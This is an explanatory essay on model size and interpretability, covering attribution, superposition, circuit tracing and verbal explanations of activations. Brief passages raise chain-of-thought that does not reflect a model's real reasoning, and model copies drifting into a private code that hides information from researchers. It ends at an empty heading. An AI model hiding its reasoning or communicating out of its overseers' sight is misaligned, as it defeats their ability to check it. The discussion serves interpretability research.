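# Whether larger language models are harder to interpret, and whether smaller ones can match them

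## What size, interpretability and matching performance mean

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the predictions are good. Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) counts all the learnable variables or weights in a system as parameters, and a model's size usually means this count. The well-known models of 2018 and 2019 had between a hundred million and 1.5 billion parameters, while the largest of 2026 have trillions. Engineers don't set these numbers by hand, and a company can train a very capable model without knowing how it arrives at its answers. Interpretability is the research field that tries to explain how models arrive at their answers.

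Two disputes about size have grown up around that field. One is whether adding parameters makes a model impossible to explain with the methods researchers have. The other is whether smaller models, many of which learn from the output of larger ones, do language tasks just as well, which would make great size unnecessary. If a small model does the same work as a large one and is easier to interpret, a hospital that installs the large one accepts opacity it could have avoided. If the small model does worse, or is just as hard to interpret, opacity looks more like something that comes with capability. Which of these is true depends a good deal on what one means by "size", "interpret" and "the same work".

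### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers or close relatives of them. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, so the list for "it" can pick up information about the noun that "it" refers to. A feed-forward network then works on each position separately. It expands the list into a longer one, applies a simple function that pushes many of the entries towards zero, and shrinks the result back to the original length. A neuron is one entry in that longer list. Attention heads and feed-forward networks both add their results to the token's existing list, so each layer adjusts the output of earlier layers. After the last layer, the model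 converts the last token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

A model's activations are the numbers it holds at one layer and one token. Unlike parameters, which stay fixed after training, activations change with every input. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with roughly 120 million parameters that interpretability researchers still use, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and its activations at each layer and token form a list of 768 numbers. The model card for *Kimi K3*, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives 93 layers, 96 heads and lists of 7,168 numbers.

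### Three ways of counting size

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token, so one number describes its size. Many recent models are instead mixtures of experts. Their layers contain several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters. Its router picks two of eight experts, so about 13 billion of the model's 47 billion parameters are active for any one token. Mixtral therefore needs about as much computation per token as a 13-billion-parameter dense model, but as much memory as a 47-billion-parameter one, because the router may select any of the experts for the next token.

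Whether to measure a model's size by its active or total parameters depends on the purpose. The active count seems more relevant to explaining a single predicted token, because the experts that the router skipped did not contribute to it. A full account of the model would have to cover all the parameters. The total also tracks how many facts a model can recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested a large set of models on about 1,300 factual questions of varying obscurity. Among 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%.

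Both counts are less exact than they look. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives its model's active parameters as 3.31 billion under one convention and 3.75 billion under another, because only the larger count includes the table that turns tokens into numbers. Outsiders' estimates can be off by more than that. Before Kimi K3's weights came out, *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimated 50 billion active parameters, but the model card lists 104 billion.

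Training compute, the third measure, is the amount of arithmetic that went into training. A standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the active ones, in a mixture of experts) and D the number of training tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ operations. So does a model with a tenth of the parameters and ten times the text. Regulators like this measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, points out that the EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that pose "systemic risks". By the formula, a dense model that trains on 10 trillion tokens crosses the line at about 170 billion parameters, and one that trains on 50 trillion crosses it at about 33 billion. A model can thus be small to store and large by the standard of the law. Below, "size" without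 a qualifier means the total parameter count.

### How big models are in 2026

There is no official line between small and large models. People often call a model small if it has fewer than about 40 billion parameters, which means it can run on a good personal computer. Medium models have up to a few hundred billion parameters and need a server. The largest open-weight models have more than a trillion. The table shows examples across this range. The figures for the two small models come from *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026), those for the medium model from *K2-Horizon* (2026), and those for Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI.

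| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | 17% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 11% |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 375 billion | 23 billion | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 4% |

The leading American companies do not publish the sizes of their best models, and the outside estimates given here are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. Li fitted a line relating factual recall to size across 93 open-weight models, then used it to estimate the sizes of closed models from their scores. The first version put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence, who give only their first names, reran the code, removed ambiguous questions, corrected a scoring rule that inflated the scores of small models, and got about 1.5 trillion. They took the gap as a sign that the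 method was fragile and did not claim that their own figure was correct. Li's revised estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The same method gives Claude Opus 4.6 about 1.3 trillion parameters and the later Claude Opus 4.8 only 236 billion, which Li attributes to the newer model declining to answer more often.

Frontier models also haven't grown steadily in size. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Epoch AI guessed that the largest leading models of the Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generation had around 400 billion parameters, well below the original GPT-4. Because frontier models are not always the largest ever built, evidence about one group does not necessarily apply to the other.

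### What counts as interpreting a model

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a demanding standard for understanding a network. It requires knowing enough about the network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve a practical goal such as controlling it. They distinguish models that are interpretable by design from two later lines of work on networks that were not. One is about why a model made a particular decision, and the other is about how a model solves a whole class of problems. Post-hoc interpretability, which means explaining a model after training, covers several activities that have little in common.

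Attribution links an output to parts of the input, but does not show what happens in between. A researcher deletes or alters words and measures how much the probability of the answer changes, or estimates this from the model's gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes). The attribution succeeds if removing the highlighted words changes the answer and removing the others does not. This can be enough to reveal that a model relies on the wrong thing. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, which a map of the important pixels would show.

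A probe tests whether a model's activations contain information about a property the researcher has chosen in advance, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. The researcher runs many sentences through the model, records the activations at some layer, and trains a simple classifier to predict the property from them. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the activations contain that information. This doesn't show that the model uses it, because, as Sharkey and colleagues stress, probes detect correlations and not causes. It would be stronger evidence if changing the activations along the direction the probe found also changed what the model writes.

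Researchers can also start from a component, such as a neuron, and ask what it is for. They collect the passages that activate the neuron most strongly, write a description ("legal language", for example) and test whether it predicts the neuron's activity on new text. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads, so much recent work describes features instead. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that represents something a person can name. A model may hold more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. This succeeds if the descriptions predict the features' activity and the dictionary loses little of what the original activations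 contained.

Tracing a circuit means finding the connected components that together carry out one behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues describe such reverse engineering as decomposing the network, proposing what its parts do, and checking the proposal. The check often uses ablation, which means switching off a component to see what breaks. A good circuit reproduces the behaviour by itself, and the behaviour fails without it. In one example they give, a small transformer learned to do modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) using a Fourier transform, a method built on waves, rather than carrying digits as a person would. Researchers recognised the method only in retrospect. The model's small size made the analysis practicable, but the method was still hard to guess.

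Finally, one can read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before their answer. This requires no access to activations and no special training. It works if the written reasoning produced the answer, so that changing a step changes the conclusion as a reader would expect. Fluent reasoning that the answer did not depend on would be worse than none, because it would give readers a false sense of understanding.

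A model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Kimi K3 always writes out its reasoning, and its interface returns that reasoning, so users can follow a supposed argument for its answer. Tracing the circuit behind that answer through 93 layers is much harder. GPT-2 small produces no useful written reasoning, but it has few enough parts that a researcher can switch off each head in turn. Anyone who claims that larger models are harder or easier to interpret therefore has to specify the method.

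### One behaviour or the whole model

Even when the method is fixed, calling a model "hard to interpret" can mean either that explaining one of its behaviours takes a lot of effort or that people have explained little of the model.

Explaining a whole model can require describing far more neurons than explaining one of its outputs. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons. Kimi K3 has about 250 million, based on 92 mixture-of-experts layers, 896 experts per layer and 3,072 neurons per expert. Perfect descriptions of 10,000 neurons would cover 27% of GPT-2 small's neurons and 0.004% of Kimi K3's. Yet someone who wants to know why Kimi K3 refused one request may need to understand only a few dozen of its neurons or features.

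The effort needed to explain each behaviour matters most when debugging a known fault. It is a poor guide for someone who wants assurance that a model has no hidden, dangerous behaviour, because the danger might be in a part that nobody has examined. That person needs to know the share of the model that has been explained, which automation can increase without improving any single explanation.

### What it takes to match a larger model

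Claims that a small model "matches" a large one vary just as much. The most basic version is equal loss, where loss is the average error in predicting the next token. It is usually calculated as the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Because loss is averaged over all kinds of text, two models with the same loss can have different strengths. The comparison also requires testing both models on the same text, split into tokens the same way.

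More often the claim concerns a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Equal scores on one benchmark don't show that two models perform equally well on others. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 both score 93.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, according to Moonshot AI. But GPT-5.5 scores 27.1 to Kimi K3's 23.4 on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, and 14 to Kimi K3's 42 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects. Scores on agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps with tools, also depend on the software around the model, and the companies do not always run their rivals' models in the same software as their own.

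A third possible meaning is equal performance on one narrow task, such as sorting customer complaints or extracting dates from contracts. This is the easiest standard for a small model to meet, and the only one that matters to many buyers. It is also all that the argument about opacity requires in such cases. A bank that needs complaints sorted has no use for a model's knowledge of physics, so it gives up nothing by using a readable small model that sorts them as well as a large one.

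A company selling a general assistant needs a stronger kind of match, in which users could swap one model for the other on any task without loss. Nobody can test every task, so any such claim extrapolates from the tasks that were tested. The results in *K2-Horizon* show how this could go wrong. Its 375-billion-parameter model beats two versions of GPT-5.6 on a benchmark of banking tasks, but expert-level science remains its main gap to the closed models. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, it avoids false answers far better than all three closed models in the comparison, but all three answer more questions correctly. The smaller model would therefore suit users who mainly want to avoid invented facts better than users who want broad factual knowledge.

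## The case that larger models are harder to interpret

The idea that better models are harder to understand predates today's chatbots. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) wrote that accuracy and interpretability were in tension because the most accurate models for large datasets were often so complex that even experts struggled to interpret them. More recently, Puglisi, Valdés and Metzger argue in *Neurons to Words*, a 2025 conference paper, that frontier models have become harder to understand as their parameter counts have grown, and that mechanistic methods work mainly on smaller models.

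People who hold this view give five reasons. Larger models have more parts, explaining them takes more work, they hold more features in superposition, they have abilities that people lack concepts for, and their parts can compensate for one another. Several of these reasons depend on something other than the parameter count.

### More parts to explain

Describing every neuron in Kimi K3 takes nearly 7,000 times as many descriptions as it does in GPT-2 small. If the explanation also has to cover how neurons affect one another, the number of things to describe grows faster with model size. GPT-2 small has about 680 million pairs of neurons, and Kimi K3 has about 3 × 10¹⁶.

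Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, give the general form of this argument. As the number of inputs, training examples and model components grows, the number of possible interactions among them grows exponentially, so nobody can check them all. They argue that this isn't necessary because, in their experience, only a few interactions have much influence on an output, and those usually involve a small number of parts. Their method, SPEX, removes many parts at once in carefully chosen combinations and uses the results to identify the interactions responsible. If influence is just as concentrated in larger models, the work depends on the number of influential interactions, which need not grow as fast as the number of parts.

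Even a small network can take a lot of computing power to interpret. Puglisi and colleagues trained a tiny network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained language models to describe the activations of its first layer in words. Each image produced only 1,568 activations, but the language models had 7.3 billion and 46.7 billion parameters, and training them took two and three days on nine graphics processors. Puglisi and colleagues believe the method would work on networks of any size, given enough computing power, but they tried it on only one layer, whose contents they had already worked out by hand.

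In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei writes that the company found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more, and that bigger models are "more complicated still". If these figures are right, nobody has come close to cataloguing every feature in a model of any useful size. The number of features is therefore a good reason to think larger models are further from being fully explained, but a weaker reason to choose a small model in the hope of explaining all of it.

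### The cost of attribution

A common way to attribute an output to the input is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. It treats the words of a prompt as players who share the credit for the model's answer. To find one word's share, imagine adding the words to an empty prompt one at a time, in every possible order. The word's share is the average change in the answer's score at the moment it is added:

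φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(words before i, and i) − v(words before i)]

Here n is the number of words, the sum runs over all n! orders, and v is the model's score when only the listed words are present.

Suppose a model scores the review "not bad" at 0.3 for positive sentiment, "not" alone at −0.1, "bad" alone at −0.6 and an empty review at 0. If "not" is added first, it contributes −0.1 and "bad" then contributes 0.4. If "bad" is added first, it contributes −0.6 and "not" then contributes 0.9. The average contributions are 0.4 for "not" and −0.1 for "bad", which add up to the model's score of 0.3.

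This took four evaluations of the model, one for each subset of the words. With n words it takes 2ⁿ evaluations, or about a million for 20 words and 10³⁰ for 100. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit at about 20 inputs. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026), which measured how 100 adjectives affect language models, had to use an approximation.

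But n is the length of the input, so a 20-word prompt needs about a million evaluations whether the model is GPT-2 small or Kimi K3. Kimi K3 uses about 870 times as many parameters per token as GPT-2 small, so each evaluation takes very roughly 870 times as much arithmetic. Adding ten words to the prompt multiplies the number of evaluations by 1,024. By this measure, explaining how GPT-2 small handles a 30-word prompt takes more arithmetic than explaining how Kimi K3 handles a 20-word prompt.

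Explanation methods can avoid the exponential computation that exact Shapley values require. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP approximates the values by testing a sample of the subsets and fitting a weighted linear formula to the results. For inputs of thousands of tokens, *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) describes training a second network to predict the Shapley values. Integrated Gradients, which requires access to the model's internals, adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Sarpong and Commey report that it typically takes 20 to 300 steps, a number that does not double with each extra word. These shortcuts are less reliable, however. In one comparison that Sarpong and Commey cite, the median rank correlation between different methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

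The price per evaluation still matters. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, put a typical sampling-based explanation at about 1,000 queries, so explaining 50 of GPT-4o's answers takes 50,000 queries and costs more than $100. They found that they could often run the explanation on a small model instead. After testing whether the small model's explanations were faithful enough for the task, they used them only for inputs on which both models gave the same answer. This cut the cost by 88% and kept over 90% of the fidelity, but the method cannot explain answers that only the large model gets right.

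Large models do make the problem worse indirectly, because people give them longer documents. In *Focus-LIME*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 questions about long legal contracts, then explained the answers with LIME, which deletes random sets of words and fits a simple formula to the changes in the answer. They scored each explanation by how much the answer changed when they deleted the words the explanation ranked highest. With 1,000 samples per document, LIME scored zero for both models, because that was too few samples to separate the important words from thousands of irrelevant ones. When a small model first picked out the relevant passages and LIME deleted words only within them, the score for GPT-4o rose to 0.48, although GPT-4o itself was unchanged and still received the rest of the contract.

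Attributing a model's output to single words can also miss the cause. Butler and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem with an obvious right answer, which it got right only 8% of the time. Standard attribution methods pointed to the word "trolley", but replacing it with "tram" made little difference. SPEX, a method for finding influential combinations of words, traced the error to four words together: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four brought the failure rate close to zero. *SPEX*, the paper that introduced the method, reports that it handles about 1,000 inputs, while earlier techniques for finding such combinations stopped at about 20. According to *ProxySPEX*, SPEX still needs tens of thousands of model runs, which can be prohibitive for large models. *ProxySPEX* introduces a method of the same name that needs about a tenth as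 many.

The number of subsets grows exponentially with model size only if the players are parts of the model. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) assigns credit to attention heads, and notes that the 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 already have 4,096 subsets. The 96 heads in one layer of Kimi K3 have about 8 × 10²⁸. But the exact calculation is infeasible for the small model too, because the 144 heads in all of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. The paper therefore considers only single heads and pairs, which leaves 78 terms for a layer of GPT-2 and 4,656 for a layer of Kimi K3. The larger model still requires more computation, but a manageable amount.

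### More features in superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. Representing more features helps a network recover the list, but features that share dimensions interfere with one another. When features are rare, two of them seldom occur together, so interference causes little error and the network represents more features than it has dimensions.

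One of their networks stored five features in two dimensions, with each feature's direction pointing to a corner of a regular pentagon. The cosine between two directions measures their overlap, and is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31, and those two corners apart have −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, reading the activations along each direction gives 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The network can subtract 0.31 from each reading and set negative results to zero, which leaves only feature 1.

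Suppose features 1 and 3 are active together. The reading for each is only 0.19, because they partly cancel, while the reading for feature 2, which lies between them, is 0.62. After the same correction, the output contains feature 2, which was inactive, and omits features 1 and 3. A researcher who reads activations along a single direction can make the same mistake. Looking at neurons instead doesn't help, because a feature in superposition is a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many unrelated patterns (Grindrod, 2026, *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*).

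Real models have thousands of dimensions, which leaves far more room. Two random directions in d dimensions have a cosine above e, in either direction, with probability at most 2exp(−de²/2). N directions form about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than e is at most N² × exp(−de²/2). If that is less than 1, there must be some set of N directions with no such pair. This guarantees room for about

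N = exp(de²/4)

nearly perpendicular directions. The table uses e = 0.1. The last column is the typical error in reading one feature of strength 1 when 100 others of the same strength are active, if all of them point in random directions.

| Width d | Directions guaranteed | Typical overlap of two directions (1/√d) | Error from 100 other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 28,000 | 0.016 | 0.16 |
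| 7,168 (Kimi K3) | 61 million | 0.012 | 0.12 |
| 16,384 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.008 | 0.08 |

The guarantee is a minimum, and for narrow models it is far below the true number. For GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, it gives about seven directions, although 768 perpendicular ones exist. But it does show how quickly the number of directions grows with width. Making a model four times as wide, from 4,096 to 16,384 dimensions, multiplies the guaranteed number by about 20 trillion.

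This is the strongest theoretical reason to expect larger models to hold more features than anyone can list. But the same geometry also makes each feature easier to read. If the number of features stays fixed, making a model four times as wide halves the error in reading a feature. The squared error is about k/d, where d is the model's width and k is the number of other features active at the same time, so wider models are noisier to read only if k grows faster than d. A wider model could store millions of extra features that each appear once in a million tokens, making the list of features much longer while adding very little noise.

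It isn't clear how many features models add as they grow. In one of Elhage and colleagues' experiments, where all features were equally important, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features learned, so the number of features per dimension stayed the same. They left open whether superposition in real models would disappear with enough scale, stay constant as a share of features, or increase. They expected mixture-of-experts models to have less of it, because such models can keep specialised neurons that use no compute when idle. That would apply to Kimi K3, which is a mixture-of-experts model.

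Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied both toy models and real language models. In the toy models, the number of features with small overlaps grew roughly as half the square of the width, much faster than Elhage and colleagues' doubling would suggest. The real models came from four open-weight families and had about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Each has an output matrix with one direction for every token in its vocabulary. These directions had to overlap because there were many more tokens than dimensions. Their average squared overlap was roughly inversely proportional to the model's width, as the geometry predicts, so wider models had less interference.

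That result covers the case most favourable to large models, since a wider model does not necessarily have a larger vocabulary but may represent more features. The result may also not extend to the largest models. Liu, Liu and Gore observe that between 70 billion and 700 billion parameters, developers have mostly added depth, which does not spread directions apart.

Elhage and colleagues also suggest that encouraging superposition could help smaller models match larger ones. A small model that caught up this way would hold the same features in less space and, by this measure, be harder to read than the model it replaced. So superposition doesn't support a general preference for small models, though it does make large ones more work to study. For a very large model, the researchers expected that finding the features would start from a table of activations with millions of neurons and billions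 of tokens, and might require a dictionary with at least a thousand times as many entries as the model has neurons.

### Abilities that people lack concepts for

All this assumes that researchers can identify a feature once they have isolated it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that models may rely on previously unknown concepts, and describe the models' cognition as "potentially alien". Their clearest examples are tasks that people cannot do, such as predicting a protein's structure from its sequence. Similarly, Elhage and colleagues suggest that if AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, had learned an important chemical structure that was new to science, its developers might find the corresponding feature and not recognise it.

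Larger models plausibly have more such concepts, since they can do more, but small models can be strange too. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that a model 1% the size of GPT-3 beats humans at predicting the next token. The network that did modular addition with a Fourier transform was also small, and any schoolchild could learn its task. In all these examples, training found a solution people would not have thought of. That can happen in a small model that is very good at one thing. If a small model matched a large one on protein folding, its users would presumably face the same unfamiliar chemistry.

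Researchers can also come to understand some unfamiliar concepts. Mathematicians had known about Fourier transforms for two centuries before researchers recognised one inside a transformer. In other cases, people may have to learn the concept from the model. Amodei mentions recent papers in which interpretability helped scientists understand patterns that models had found in DNA and protein sequences. Such work is slow and requires experts in the subject as well as in neural networks. If larger models keep acquiring abilities at the edge of human knowledge, the shortage of people who could recognise what the models have learned may become a bigger obstacle than the number of features.

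### Parts that cover for one another

Researchers who use ablation assume that switching off an important component will change what the model does. But if either of two attention heads can supply the answer by itself, switching off only one changes nothing, and a researcher who tests heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Shapley values would give each head half the credit, because each makes the difference in half of the possible orders in which the two can be switched on, but computing them means testing the heads in combination.

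Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* reports that researchers have found many independent clusters of components in real models that do exactly the same thing. They have also seen "emergent self-repair", in which other components change their behaviour to take over the function of a part that has been switched off. This is a bigger problem for researchers than duplicates, which were working all along and which a thorough search would find. When a model repairs itself, the experiment has changed the mechanism it was supposed to measure.

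Searching for backups takes longer in a larger model because there are more pairs of heads to check. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs, while Kimi K3 has about 40 million. Researchers may be able to shorten the search. When Butler and colleagues analysed how attention heads contributed to answers on high-school history questions, the heads in early layers acted largely independently, and most of the interactions in later layers were among heads in the same layer. If that held for Kimi K3, a researcher could start with its roughly 424,000 same-layer pairs. But this is one analysis of one subject, and checking only same-layer pairs would miss any backup in another layer.

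None of this shows that redundancy increases with size. Quanta Magazine describes the phenomenon without giving a trend. A larger model has more room for spare copies, but if models are short of room, as superposition suggests, training might use the extra space for new features instead of duplicates. Only measurements of circuits in models of different sizes can settle this. For now, redundancy is a good reason to distrust simple ablations in models of any size, but it may not make larger models harder to interpret.

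### Size or the pace of progress

Researchers who worry that larger models are harder to interpret give different reasons. Puglisi and colleagues blame the growth in parameters. Butler and colleagues, writing in April 2026, blame "complexity at scale", which includes the number of inputs and training examples as well as model components, and they present their own algorithms as a way to deal with it.

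Amodei's essay is mainly about whether interpretability will be ready in time. It describes superposition as blocking progress until sparse autoencoders made it possible to extract features from models of all sizes. Amodei was willing to "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years, but worried that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, before the tools were ready. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

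The essay's remedies fit that diagnosis. Amodei asks companies and academics to do more interpretability research, and governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices. He also wants export controls on chips to preserve an American lead of a year or two, part of which could be used to finish the research. The essay does not propose building smaller models.

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that some leading models after GPT-4 were much smaller than GPT-4. This should have made interpretability easier if the obstacle is the number of parameters. But it would have helped little if the obstacle is that capabilities improve faster than the tools for examining them, because the smaller models were also more capable and arrived sooner than larger ones would have.

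## The case that more capable models can be easier to interpret

Some researchers expect models to become easier to interpret as they become more capable. Their arguments are mostly about capability rather than parameter count. A more capable model might form cleaner concepts, which people would recognise more easily. It might be good enough at writing to describe its own activations. Or it might do its deliberate reasoning in a small part of those activations, which researchers could learn to read without understanding the rest.

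### Cleaner concepts

In a talk around 2017, Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, showed a curve of how easy models are to interpret as they get stronger. Very simple models are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger ones are hard, because they can't express the right concepts and instead use a mixture of bad heuristics, which is more complicated than the right concepts. This dip in the curve is called the "valley of confused abstractions". Even stronger models form crisp concepts that people recognise, so the curve rises again. In the original drawing, it eventually falls a second time, as models move beyond human concepts.

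*Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea to language models. It offers the guess that GPT-2 may be too small to fully grasp that "cheese" and "fromage" mean the same thing, while a bigger model would have one concept for both. If so, a researcher who wants to find everything the bigger model does with cheese has only one concept to look for.

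Olah's evidence came from image models. A network that recognises handwritten digits with no hidden layer is easy to understand because it only adds up weighted pixels. Adding one hidden layer makes it very hard to understand. Large convolutional networks are perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, has quite a few neurons that people can recognise, and the later InceptionV1 seems more readable still. In a comment on the post, Olah called these observations qualitative and unsystematic and asked people not to take the graph too seriously.

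Olah also listed other possible causes. The more readable networks learned from harder datasets, so they may have memorised less. A feature that detects one memorised image is very rare, and rare features are the easiest for networks to store in superposition. Larger networks might also have had less superposition because they had more neurons, or the trend might be peculiar to vision. For language models, Olah suspects that superposition is "really the driving force". If so, the shape of the curve depends on how the number of features grows relative to width, a question that Elhage and colleagues left open.

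Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, objects that the curve is wrong for language models. Tiny image models were very hard to interpret, but one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones. The post's author replies that this could still fit the curve if one-layer transformers come before the valley and today's large models are still in it. That may be right, but unless someone says in advance how capable a model has to be to leave the valley, a large model that is hard to interpret doesn't count against the theory.

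One commenter proposes instead measuring interpretability by the total capability that people can explain. Researchers may understand nearly everything a one-layer transformer does, but it does very little. If they understood a tenth of what a much stronger model does, they could have explained more in total. By this measure, interpretability could rise with capability even as the share of each model that people can explain falls.

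Even if Olah's curve is right, it gives no reason to prefer a model with more parameters, because its horizontal axis is strength. A small model as strong as a large one would be at the same point on the curve and ought to have equally clean concepts.

### Models that converge

A related hypothesis is that different models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, because they are all learning about the same world. Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at MIT named this the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. They gave images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then checked whether items that were close together in one model's activations were also close together in the other's. Better language models matched the vision models more closely. But the match score reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and it isn't clear whether that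 is a lot or a little.

If models converged on the same concepts, interpreting them would take less work, because researchers could reuse what they learned about one model on the next. The models would be easier for people to understand only if people also used those concepts.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that a single model shares concepts across languages. The researchers asked a Claude model in Chinese for the opposite of "small" and, using a method described below, found the English words "big" and "bigger" in its middle layers. When they swapped these for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to the Chinese word for "long". So the model used one representation for both languages, much as in the cheese example. Supporting Olah's curve would also require evidence that weaker models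 lack such representations.

### Explaining activations in words

Language models, unlike image classifiers, can write descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) uses this ability to turn activations into text. The method explains one layer of a model and needs two further copies of that model.

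One copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of a token, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the description, without access to the activation, and outputs a list of numbers the same length as the activation. If the description contained enough information, that list will be close to the original.

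Both copies are trained to reduce the squared distance between the two lists. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the description as input and the original activation as the target. The verbalizer can't learn this way because it samples text, and there is no gradient through the choice of words. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

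This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. They also added a penalty to keep the verbalizer's text readable during later training. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

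The researchers measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A reconstructor that always guessed the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The summaries alone gave about 0.3 to 0.4. After reinforcement learning, the score rose to 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the model. A score of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of what guessing the mean would give, not that 70% of the statements in a description are true.

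One experiment tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and normally ended it with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" roughly half the time, each about equally often. Other attempts failed or produced odd lines, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens, or may matter most at a different layer.

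The method also helped to explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case the user described drinking vodka at three in the morning, but the method's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that the training data included prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the replies, and they searched for such data and found it. A probe probably would not have led them to this data, because a researcher has to choose in advance what a probe will detect.

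But the descriptions contain many false details. A description of a text about a Korean dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more often right than specific ones, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes in the descriptions and confirm important findings by other means. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved, so more training of the same kind may not lower it. Researchers can check claims about the input against the input itself, but they have no such check for claims about what the model was planning.

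### Gains from training and gains from size

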